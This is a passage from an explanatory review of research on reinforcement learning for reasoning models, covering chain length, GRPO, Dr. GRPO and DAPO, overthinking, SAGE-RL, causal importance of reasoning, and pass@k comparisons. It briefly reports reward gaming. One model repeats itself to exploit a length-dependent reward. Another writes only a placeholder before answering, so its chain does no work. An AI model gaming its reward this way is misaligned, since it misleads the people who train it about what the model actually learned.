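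The chains came from different teachers, so the gap may not be due to length alone. In another experiment, Yeo and colleagues built long chains artificially. They prompted a model that normally wrote short solutions to produce separate steps, such as breaking a problem down or solving part of it, had a stronger model write reflections on the work, and joined the pieces. A model trained on these chains scored 48.2% on MATH-500, and 52.4% after reinforcement learning. A model trained on about the same number of chains from QwQ scored 54.1%, and 59.4% after reinforcement learning. Chains that only had the outward form of long reasoning were less useful, both for imitation and as a starting point for further training.

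### Checking in the base model

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 competition problems to see whether it checked its work before any reinforcement learning. It did so fairly often, with phrases such as "wait" and "let's check if we made an error". R1-Zero, the version trained with reinforcement learning, did so more often, but its answers with such phrases were not necessarily more accurate than those without them.

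Yeo and colleagues searched for the origin of this behaviour in OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages that developers often use in pretraining. They found many matches in forum threads, where people propose different approaches and correct one another. They suggest that reinforcement learning mainly recombines skills the model learned from such text.

But reinforcement learning doesn't always make a base model check its work more often, even when the model already can. When Yeo and colleagues applied it directly to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 52.0% to 77.4%, but words such as "wait", "recheck" and "alternatively" became no more common. The model's answers got shorter and then longer, but never longer than at the start. As they lengthened, the model's probabilities moved back towards those of the base model, so Yeo and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty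 was pulling it back to its original behaviour. They suggest that the model was too small to develop long chains, or had seen too many short solutions in pretraining. A limit of 4,096 tokens also left it less room than R1-Zero had.

This run seems to show a 25-point gain without longer chains, but part of that gain may come from a poor starting prompt. Liu and colleagues found that the same base model scored 69.0% on MATH-500 when given only the question, but 0% with the instructions DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero. They warn that reinforcement learning on these models partly restores an ability that the prompt had suppressed.

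### Dividing the loss by answer length

Chains can also grow because of how the training software averages over tokens. In the version of GRPO that Liu and colleagues analysed, each answer counts equally, so the software divides an answer's advantage among its tokens. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, each token's share is −0.00058 in a 1,000-token answer but only −0.000058 in a 10,000-token answer. Training therefore discourages short wrong answers more strongly than long ones. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones.

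Liu and colleagues propose Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", which divides by a constant instead of the answer's length and omits the division by the standard deviation. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters using each method. In both runs, answers grew longer as the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, answers kept growing with ordinary GRPO, but their growth slowed with Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO also produced much shorter wrong answers to test questions, with about the same accuracy. The division by length therefore seems to explain much of the late growth, but not the earlier growth.

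Evidence from another kind of training supports the same conclusion. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a model that learned from both its correct and wrong answers wrote longer responses than one fine-tuned only on its correct answers.

It is unclear whether the bias affected R1-Zero. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* does not divide by length, but the code may not match it. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source PPO programs, including the one for Open-Reasoner-Zero, and found that all five divided by length even though the standard PPO formula does not. The bias may therefore have affected several early PPO runs in which chains were reported to grow.

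Dividing by the standard deviation affects which questions influence training most. The table shows the advantages in a group of eight with and without this division.

| Correct answers | Correct answer, GRPO | Wrong answer, GRPO | Correct answer, Dr. GRPO | Wrong answer, Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.88 | −0.13 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
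| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.13 | −0.88 |

The sum of the absolute values of all eight advantages roughly measures how much a question counts in training. A question with one correct answer counts about two-thirds as much as one with four under GRPO, and 44% as much under Dr. GRPO. Very hard and very easy questions therefore get a larger share of the training under GRPO than under Dr. GRPO, though each still counts less than a question whose answers are evenly split between correct and incorrect.

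*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) estimates the effect on a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, using the success rates of Llama-3.1-8B. Questions at the extremes of difficulty would get 24.7% of the total weight under GRPO and 13.9% under Dr. GRPO. The calculation assumes fixed success rates, but in a real training run they would change as the model improved. *DisCO* (2025) objects that Dr. GRPO also favours questions of medium difficulty and so has its own bias.

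### Runaway length

Chains can also grow too long. Yeo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long chains, then rewarded them only for correct answers. The chains grew until they reached the limit of about 16,000 tokens. More of them were cut off before giving an answer, and accuracy eventually fell to near zero. The share of cut-off chains stopped rising before it reached 100%, which suggests that the limit had begun to shorten the chains.

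To control the growth, Yeo and colleagues designed the cosine reward, which depends on length as well as correctness and follows part of a cosine curve. A correct answer earns more if it is short, and a wrong answer loses less if it is long. Reaching the length limit brings a separate penalty. GRPO creates similar incentives by accident, but here the researchers could choose their size. With the new reward, the length and accuracy of the Llama model became much more stable, and its test scores improved.

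Chain length depended heavily on the training settings. When Yeo and colleagues rewarded long correct answers more than short ones, length grew explosively. Chains also grew when they lowered the reward for correct answers relative to the reward for wrong ones. They compare this to risk aversion, since a model with less to gain from a correct answer needs a higher chance of being right before it stops.

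With enough training, the model learned to exploit the cosine reward by repeating itself on hard questions, which made its chains longer and reduced the penalty for a wrong answer. The word "alternatively", which often marks a switch to a new approach, became less common. A separate penalty for repeated phrases made the chains shorter and raised test scores. At least in this experiment, some of the added length contributed nothing to the reasoning.

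A higher token limit for reasoning didn't always help. Yeo and colleagues trained three copies of the Llama model with limits of about 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, using the same number of training samples for each. The copy with the 8,000-token limit did best. They conclude that a model may need more training to make good use of a longer limit.

In these experiments, imitation produced long chains more reliably than reinforcement learning did. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 84.0% on MATH-500 after fine-tuning on QwQ's chains, compared with 77.4% after reinforcement learning alone. Reinforcement learning after the fine-tuning raised the score to 85.9%.

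### DAPO

*DAPO* (2025), short for Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization, is a widely used method that makes several changes to GRPO for long chains of thought.

DAPO averages the loss over all the tokens in a group. Suppose a group contains one correct answer of 1,000 tokens and one wrong answer of 9,000. GRPO with division by length gives each answer half the weight, so a token in the short answer counts nine times as much as a token in the long one. DAPO gives all 10,000 tokens the same weight. A long wrong answer therefore no longer gets a weaker penalty per token, but long answers have more influence overall.

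DAPO also sets separate limits on how much a token's probability can rise and fall, and raises the upper one. With a limit of 20% in both directions, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one with a probability of 0.01 can only reach 0.012. Words that would start an unusual approach are often improbable, so the 20% limit makes them slow to become more common. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) describes the higher limit as a way to encourage exploration. The higher limit also helps to prevent the model's answers from becoming so alike that training has no differences left to compare.

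Groups in which every answer is correct or every answer is wrong produce no learning, so DAPO discards them and samples other questions until the batch is full. With this method, called dynamic sampling, every question in the batch affects training, but *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) points out that generating the extra answers takes more computation.

DAPO discourages overly long answers by gradually reducing the reward once an answer passes a set length. It also drops the KL penalty because, as *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) explains, a model learning to reason may need to move far from its starting point.

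*EFRame* (2025) warns that when all the answers in a GRPO group are equally right or wrong, any smaller reward, such as a length penalty, determines the advantages. Suppose all eight answers are wrong and four of them lose 0.01 for being too long. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the short answers have an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1, the same as if four had been correct and four wrong. The model then learns to give shorter wrong answers. DAPO's dynamic sampling prevents this by discarding such groups before the length penalty can affect training.

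| | GRPO with division by length | Dr. GRPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it divides the loss by | Each answer's length | A constant | Total tokens in the group |
| Division by standard deviation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Groups with all answers right or all wrong | Kept, but teach nothing | Kept, but teach nothing | Replaced |
| Limits on raising and lowering probabilities | Equal | Equal | Higher for raising |

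### Recipes from 2026

Several recipes published in 2026 keep GRPO's basic method and change how they choose or weight questions. In *LongZero* (2026), the model writes its own questions about long documents and tries each one several times. The researchers keep a question as soon as the model has answered it both correctly and incorrectly, and discard it if the first several answers agree. This filter has much the same effect as dynamic sampling, but it runs before training. It kept 13.1% of the questions from Qwen3-8B and 17.7% of those from the smaller Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Many of the questions that the model always got wrong were faulty, for instance because two documents gave different values for the same thing.

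*Learning from Hard Prompts* builds on DAPO and increases the advantages on hard questions. Dr. GRPO does nearly the opposite by reducing their share of the training, so researchers have not settled how much a model should practise on problems it rarely solves. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2026), which trains models to understand very short video dramas, keeps DAPO's separate limits and averaging over tokens but leaves out dynamic sampling.

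These recipes come from research papers, often on small open models, and may differ from what the largest developers do. They suggest that researchers have become more cautious about length. In early 2025, many saw growing chains as a sign that a model was learning to reason. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, treats it as a fault when chains grow but accuracy doesn't, and recommends switching to Dr. GRPO to fix it.

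## How much of a long chain does useful work

A long chain can contain little serial work, as in the earlier example of summing the primes below 20. To separate length from depth, researchers need problems of known depth. *ReEfBench* (2026) generates such problems in logic, and defines a statement's depth as the fewest inference steps needed to derive it.

Suppose Anna is older than Ben, Ben is older than Carl, and Carl is older than Dora. Showing that Anna is older than Dora takes two steps: Anna is older than Carl, so she is older than Dora. The reasoning has a depth of two even if a model writes fifty lines.

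The depth of most problems in mathematics and programming is unknown, so researchers study the chains themselves. They cut chains short, find where the correct answer first appears, or measure how much the final answer depends on the text before it.

### Cutting the chain short

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, measured how much of the end of a chain could be cut with the model still answering correctly. They split each correct chain into steps of at least 12 words, at paragraph breaks and at words such as "so" and "wait". They kept only the first step, inserted the marker that ends the model's reasoning, and asked for an answer. They repeated this with the first two steps, the first three, and so on. If the model first answers correctly after step 4 of a 20-step chain, the other 16 steps count as redundant, so the chain's redundancy is 80%.

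Four reasoning models produced 1,880 correct chains on 60 problems from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500. The shortened chains were also given to GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, to see whether another model could answer from them.

| Model | GSM8K, same model answers | GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini answers | MATH-500, same model answers | MATH-500, GPT-4o-mini answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.8% | 58.1% | 69.0% | 58.2% |
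| QwQ-32B | 92.5% | 59.7% | 91.0% | 60.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 67.5% | 34.1% | 61.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 90.6% | 33.5% | 90.9% | 31.0% |

In six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the first step alone was enough for at least half of the correct chains. Qwen3's chains on MATH-500 averaged about 62 steps.

These figures probably overstate how much of the reasoning was useless. The models were never tested without a chain, so a problem that a model could have solved immediately counts as one that needed a single step. This may also explain the large gap between Qwen3 and GPT-4o-mini, since Qwen3 may be better at mathematics and need less help from the chain. Zhai and colleagues instead attribute the gap to Qwen3's familiarity with its own style of writing.

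Lucky guesses also raise the figures, because the test stops at the first correct answer even if the model would have got it wrong again one step later. If each early guess had an independent 5% chance of being right, 20 guesses would include at least one correct answer 64% of the time. Real guesses from neighbouring steps are likely to be similar, so the effect should be smaller.

Harder problems needed a larger share of the chain. DeepSeek-R1 needed an average of 1.6 steps on the easiest level of MATH-500 and 19 on the hardest, and its redundancy fell from 71.5% to 58.9%. All four models showed the same pattern, but their redundancy on the hardest level still ranged from 46% to 85%.

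### Where the correct answer first appears

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, looked for the first step in which the correct answer appears in the text. They divided that step's position by the total number of steps to get the Ratio of the First Correct Step (RFCS). If the answer first appears in step 12 of 20, the RFCS is 0.6. A ratio of 1 means the model stopped as soon as it had written the correct answer.

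They calculated this for three models on MATH-500: R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1; DeepScaleR, which is the same model after more reinforcement learning; and Qwen3-8B. For each model, more than half of the correct responses continued past the first correct answer. In one example, the model reached the answer after 500 tokens and then wrote another 452 tokens of checks and restatements. DeepScaleR and Qwen3-8B did not do much better than the small distilled model, so neither extra training nor greater ability had eliminated the unnecessary text.

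This measure needs no forced answers, but it has a different weakness. A model may write the correct number as a guess, or as one of several possibilities, before it has good reason to choose it. Steps that later establish the answer would then count as unnecessary.

Long responses are also wrong more often. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work on 2025 AIME problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes didn't. In 72% of these problems, the longer responses were more likely to be wrong. This compares responses to the same problem, so the pattern isn't just a result of hard problems needing longer chains. But it doesn't show that the extra length caused the errors, because a model that makes an early mistake may keep writing as it tries to recover.

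### Outcome rewards and length penalties

Researchers call this behavior overthinking. One simple reason for it is that an outcome reward is the same for a correct answer of 500 tokens and one of 50,000, so an extra check doesn't reduce the reward as long as the chain stays within the token limit. Another is the bias that some training programs introduce by dividing by answer length.

Zhai and colleagues present a stronger claim as a theorem. In their model, solving a problem takes K successful moves, each attempt at a move succeeds with probability p, and the solver can also write idle text or stop. They claim that when only the outcome is rewarded, no solver that stops after a finite average time can be optimal.

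The claim fails if the solver can detect when it has finished, because it can then keep trying until it has made K successful moves and stop. This always succeeds and takes K/p attempts on average, or 10 if K is 5 and p is 0.5. The claim does hold if the solver can never detect whether its attempts have succeeded, since one more attempt always slightly improves its chance. Overthinking therefore depends partly on how well a model can check its own work, and outcome rewards don't inevitably cause it.

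The usual remedy is a length penalty, which subtracts a small amount from the reward for each token. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and the penalty is 0.0001 per token, a 1,000-token check lowers the reward by 0.1. The check then increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. A heavy penalty can therefore teach a model to skip useful checks as well as useless ones.

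### SAGE-RL

Huang and colleagues tried to shorten chains without a penalty. They call their method SAGE, for Self-Aware Guided Efficient Reasoning. It searches for short chains as follows:

1. The model samples several possible next steps for each unfinished chain.
2. The software scores every resulting chain by the average log-probability that the model gives to its tokens, and keeps the highest-scoring ones.
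3. When one of these chains ends its reasoning, the software accepts it, and the model writes an answer.

An earlier version of the search, which worked one token at a time, scored 92% on 100 MATH-500 problems with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and used 2,609 tokens per response, compared with 84% and 3,419 tokens for ordinary sampling. Huang and colleagues also found that whenever the search reached a point where the model might stop, the marker for ending the reasoning was the most probable continuation. They conclude that models contain an implicit signal for when to stop, and that ordinary sampling hides it.

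The search shows that short, correct chains exist and that the model's own probabilities can help find them. It is weaker evidence that a model writing a single chain can detect when to stop, because the search compares several chains and discards most of them. The small sample and a limit of about 10,000 tokens may explain much of the accuracy gap, since ordinary sampling with the same model scored 91.6% in a later test on all 500 problems.

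SAGE-RL uses the search during reinforcement learning. For each question, the model produces two responses with SAGE and six with ordinary sampling, and the reward still depends only on correctness. If the SAGE responses are correct more often, training makes similar short chains more likely. The finished model then needs no search. The table shows accuracy and average response length for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B after different kinds of training. LC-R1 and Efficient Reasoning use length penalties.

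| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 91.6%, 3,871 tokens | 51.9%, 11,305 tokens | 37.1%, 12,540 tokens |
| LC-R1 | 87.3%, 2,076 tokens | 51.7%, 6,820 tokens | 35.7%, 7,458 tokens |
| Efficient Reasoning | 89.8%, 2,408 tokens | 51.9%, 6,667 tokens | 36.2%, 7,501 tokens |
| GRPO | 92.0%, 3,219 tokens | 52.5%, 8,424 tokens | 38.4%, 10,123 tokens |
| GRPO with SAGE | 93.0%, 2,141 tokens | 55.3%, 6,422 tokens | 38.0%, 6,583 tokens |

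The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution* gives the average effect of SAGE-RL as 44.1% fewer tokens and 2.1% higher accuracy. Those averages seem to compare the trained models with the original ones, so they include the effect of ordinary reinforcement learning. In the table, GRPO alone achieved 38% to 59% of the reduction in length. The model's chains got shorter under GRPO, unlike R1-Zero's, probably because the model had already learned to write long chains by imitating R1.

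Accuracy did not improve in every case. The Decoder reports that Qwen3-8B's responses on the 2025 AIME became half as long with no loss of accuracy, but Huang and colleagues report a drop from 67.3% to 66.0%. A difference of about one point means little on an exam with 30 problems, so the evidence for this model supports a large reduction in tokens but no clear change in accuracy.

SAGE-RL also made models stop sooner after the first correct answer. It added about three hours to a 27-hour training run for the smallest model. The results suggest that much of the text in these models' chains was unnecessary for competition mathematics, since training could remove it while leaving accuracy about the same or slightly higher.

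### Whether the answer depends on the chain

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) distinguishes the steps on a logical path to the answer from the steps that affect the model's predictions, because the two can differ. A chain can contain a logical solution that has no effect on the model's answer, and a model may rely on a step that is logically unnecessary.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured the effect of the whole chain on the answer. Their Causal Importance of Reasoning, or CIR, starts with the probability that the model gives to its final answer after the full chain. They cut the chain after each token, record the probability of the same answer at that point, and compare it with the final one:

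CIR = average over all cutting points of JS(probability at that point, final probability)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. It is zero if they are the same. Suppose the final probability is 90%. If it was 90% from the start, the CIR is 0, and the chain made no difference. If it stayed at 10% until the last token, the CIR is about 0.37 using natural logarithms. If it jumped from 10% to 90% halfway through, the CIR is about half that. Checking an answer after the model has settled on it therefore lowers the score, even when the earlier reasoning was essential.

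The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether another model could get the answer from the chain. Yu and colleagues remove the answer from the chain and give the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. The chain scores 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise.

They took small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models that could follow instructions but had not yet had reinforcement learning on reasoning, and trained them with an outcome reward on 40 tasks, including number puzzles, rotating matrices and sorting words. Chains were limited to 1,024 tokens. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, CIR fell during training on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so the model had mostly settled on its answer before it wrote the chain.

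Yu and colleagues checked whether the chains helped by training other copies of the model to answer immediately. On tasks where both CIR and SR ended below 0.15, the copies trained to reason scored about 5 percentage points lower on average than those trained to answer immediately. On the remaining tasks, they scored 18 points higher. Low CIR therefore identified tasks on which the chain was of little use.

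In an extreme case, the Llama model learned to write only "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions, before answering futoshiki (number-grid) puzzles. The outcome reward did not push it to write anything better.

On the hardest level of the MATH dataset, by contrast, training raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. The chains also got longer and more detailed. An outcome reward may therefore be enough to produce useful reasoning when the model can't learn to solve the problem without reasoning. Many of the 40 tasks didn't meet that condition, and the models were much smaller than leading reasoning models, so we can't infer from these results how often frontier models write chains they don't use.

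### Rewarding causal importance

Yu and colleagues also tried adding CIR directly to the reward:

reward = score for the answer + β × CIR

To save computation, they measured CIR at only ten points in each chain. In other runs they added SR to the reward instead, with its own weight, and weights of 1 gave the best results. Rewarding either measure generally improved both, and the chains contained more concrete steps and calculations. Accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone, including in three further runs with the CIR reward.

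These results show that training can make a model depend more on its chain, but they don't show that this makes it better at solving problems. A model could get a higher CIR by delaying a conclusion it could have reached immediately. The SR reward has a similar problem, because repeating the question in the chain would help GPT-4o-mini answer it. Yu and colleagues tested for this by removing paraphrases of the question from the chains, and SR still improved.

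Examples of good reasoning did more for accuracy. The team chose eight tasks on which CIR and SR had fallen close to zero, and collected worked solutions from o3-mini. They fine-tuned the model on the reasoning in these solutions, without the final answers, then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. Accuracy levelled off at about 30% with no examples, but reached roughly 50% to 63% with larger sets. Both 64 and 512 examples raised CIR to about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without any.

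The difference suggests that the model had lacked a workable method for these tasks. The added rewards could favour chains that affected the answer only if the model produced some. Adding CIR or SR to the reward did not reliably raise accuracy on tasks where the model almost never succeeded.

### The case for redundant steps

Steps that look redundant may still make a model more reliable. Suppose a model solves 90 out of 100 problems on its first attempt, then checks every answer. The checks correct five of its ten mistakes and change none of the correct answers, so its accuracy rises to 95%. The check changed nothing in 90 of the 95 correct chains, so about 95% of the checks in those chains would look redundant, even though checking halved the number of errors.

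The studies of truncation and first correct answers are both limited because they include only chains that ended correctly. They also use the known answer to decide where a chain could have stopped, which the model can't do. A check that is unnecessary on one problem may catch an error on the next.

Deleting steps one at a time, as Zhai and colleagues also do, has a related weakness. If a model works out the same result twice, either calculation can make up for the loss of the other, so each would seem unnecessary when deleted alone, even though the model needs at least one of them.

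Research on programming gives some support for keeping steps that seem redundant. In *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025), people labeled each step as essential or non-essential. On hard tasks, only small cuts were safe, even when the chain already covered all the requirements. But adding steps did not consistently help.

The value of checking depends on how often it corrects mistakes and how often it replaces correct answers with wrong ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues compared R1-Zero's responses with and without checks, but this can't show whether checking helps, because models may check more on problems they find difficult. A better test is to train or prompt a model to check less and measure how its accuracy changes across all problems. SAGE-RL comes close to this test, and its results suggest that the models it trained had been checking more than necessary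 on mathematics. They don't show that this holds for other models or for longer tasks, where an early mistake can ruin much more of the work.

### Chain length and serial depth

If longer chains reflected deeper reasoning, chains should get longer as problems get deeper. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) tested this on the MATH benchmark, using the number of equations in a problem as a rough estimate of its depth. The table gives the average chain length.

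| Estimated depth | Average tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | 558 |
| 2–3 | 586 |
| 4–6 | 662 |
| 7 or more | 839 |

Chains grew longer with depth, but only by half from the shallowest group of problems to the deepest. Across 2,317 problems, the rank correlation between depth and length was 0.221, where 1 would mean that deeper problems always had longer chains. The correlation may be weak partly because the depth estimate is imperfect, since several equations can be independent of one another and need no serial work.

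Chains of thought still helped most on the deeper problems, even though their length was a poor guide to depth. When a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters had to answer immediately, its accuracy fell from 45.5% on the shallowest group of problems to 15.4% on the deepest. With a chain of thought, its accuracy stayed between 82% and 88% in every group.

A longer chain gives a model room for more serial work, but the token count doesn't show whether the model used it. The extra text could instead be a second check, an abandoned approach or an explanation of an answer the model had already reached. It would be better evidence of deeper reasoning if, after training, a model solved problems known to need more serial steps, and failed on them when researchers cut its chain short.

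## Whether training creates new reasoning or selects what the base model could do

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to reach the right answer on its first attempt. To find out whether it also lets the model solve problems that the base model can't, researchers compare the two models' pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

### Pass@k

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Its pass@k on a benchmark is the average over the benchmark's problems.

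Suppose a benchmark has only two problems, A and B.

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| A, one attempt | 20% | 90% |
| B, one attempt | 2% | 0.01% |
| **pass@1** | **11%** | **45%** |
| A, 256 attempts | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| B, 256 attempts | 99.4% | 2.5% |
| **pass@256** | **99.7%** | **51.3%** |

With one attempt, the trained model is four times as accurate as the base model. The base model overtakes it at nine attempts and solves nearly every problem with 256 attempts. Training has made A reliable but has almost eliminated B.

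Researchers don't know p, so they have to estimate pass@k from samples. Drawing exactly k answers per problem gives a noisy result. They usually draw a larger number, n, count the correct answers, c, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain no correct one. If one of four answers is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain no correct answer, so pass@2 is 50%.

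### Where the base model overtakes

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known study of this kind, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, each before and after training with GRPO, on six benchmarks ranging from GSM8K to the 2024 AIME. They also tested two models with stronger results on the AIME, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, as well as models for programming and for mathematics with images. The largest k was 128 on most of the mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 on the hardest. They gave the base and trained models the same prompts, with no worked examples.

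The trained models were ahead at k = 1 on every benchmark, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. The pattern was the same on programming and visual problems.

Results for individual problems show the same pattern. On the AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not solved.

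Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves, on 2,000 problems from a collection called Omni-MATH, and tested it as training went on.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
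| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 hardly changed, though it rose slightly on MATH-500. The later steps added little to pass@1 and lowered pass@256 on Omni-MATH by several points. Five other training methods, including PPO and DAPO, gave much the same results as GRPO.

Trained models may score lower than their base models at large k because their answers are less varied. Yue and colleagues tested this by sampling more randomly from the trained model until its output was as varied as the base model's. The trained model improved slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k.

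### Perplexity and distillation

Yue and colleagues then asked whether the base model could have written the trained model's chains. They measured this with perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of the tokens)

For two AIME problems, researchers sampled 16 responses each from the base model and the trained model, then calculated each response's perplexity under the base model. A perplexity of 1 means the model was certain of every token, and 2 means it was on average as unsure as if predicting a coin toss. The trained model's responses fell at the low end of the range for the base model's own responses, so they looked like chains the base model was especially likely to write.

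A sample of two problems is small, and perplexity can hide a rare step because it averages over tokens. For example, a chain of 1,000 tokens might depend on one choice that the base model would make once in a million times. That choice would raise the chain's perplexity by only 1.4% compared with a choice the model was certain to make, yet the base model would almost never write the chain.

Other work also suggests that training mostly selects reasoning the base model could already produce. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers matched or beat reinforcement learning by sampling from a sharpened version of the base model's distribution, which makes likely chains even more likely. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training improves behaviour by changing the output probabilities, without reshaping the network's internal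 representations of arithmetic errors.

Distillation gave a different result. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two models built on it, one trained by reinforcement learning and one distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model stayed well above the base model as k increased. It had learned from a much stronger model's chains of thought, while the reinforcement-learning model had learned only from its own attempts.

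### What counts as new

Yue and colleagues conclude that the reasoning of trained models comes from the base model and stays within its limits. But a language model gives every token some probability, so enough samples would include every possible chain. They acknowledge this, but reply that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which they consider practical. Saying that the base model could already solve a problem therefore means that it could do so within a certain number of attempts, and the answer may change with the number chosen.

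Pass@k also assumes that something can pick out the correct answer. A user who gets 1,024 different answers to a mathematics problem and cannot check them is not much better off than with one. Yue and colleagues chose the measure to find the limits of what a model can do, and they agree that the gains at k = 1 are very useful in practice.

### Lucky guesses

With many attempts, a model may get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Lucky guesses inflate both models' scores, but they add more on problems that a model can't solve by sound reasoning.

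Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore graded the chains of thought as well as the answers. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as correct only if both the chain and the answer are correct. If eight of 1,024 attempts reach the right answer but only one does so by sound reasoning, the number of correct attempts, c in the formula, is 1 instead of 8.

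Wen and colleagues compared DAPO-Qwen-32B with its base model. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from a later version of DeepSeek-R1 graded every chain of thought several times, and they checked some of its hardest judgements by hand. When only the final answers were graded, the base model caught up, as before. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every K up to 1,024. The gap was clearest on the 2025 exam, which appeared after the base model's training data was collected, so the model can't have memorised the answers.

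The results on the other benchmarks were weaker. On MATH-500 and AMC23, the base model soon found correct solutions, which left little room for a gap. Minerva showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues attribute this to its many physics questions and free-form answers, since DAPO's training data contained only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

The grader may also have been biased toward accepting chains written in the style of a reasoning model, because it learned from one.

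Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model was guessing. They read its chains for the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved and found at least one correct chain for 24 of them. On the AIME, this was true of five of the six problems they could judge. They also removed 12 AIME problems whose answers the model could sometimes guess without reasoning, and the base model still overtook the trained one. Programming is another check, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Guessing probably explains part of the AIME result, but it can't explain the whole pattern.

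Wen and colleagues also offer a theorem on why an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer, should improve the reasoning. Suppose that 20% of a model's chains are sound, and that sound chains reach the right answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 10%. The average reward is then 0.26, with a standard deviation of about 0.44. Under GRPO with a large group, the average advantage is about +1.46 for a sound chain and −0.36 for a flawed one, so training makes sound chains more common.

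This works only if some of the sampled chains are sound to begin with, so the theorem fits the view that training selects among chains the model can already write. The selection also doesn't remove every flaw. When Wen and colleagues repeated DAPO's training, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly after 180 steps, but a substantial fraction of its chains still contained errors.

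### Gains hidden by losses

A model can learn something new even if its pass@256 falls, because the score combines gains and losses. If training lets the model solve ten new problems but makes it fail on twenty it used to solve, the total falls by ten.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over about 7,500 competition problems. The model learned to solve some test problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, mostly early in training. But it lost the ability to solve a larger number that the base model could solve.

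No number of failures proves that the base model cannot solve a problem. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. Some of the gains from training may therefore come from problems that the base model could already solve, but only rarely.

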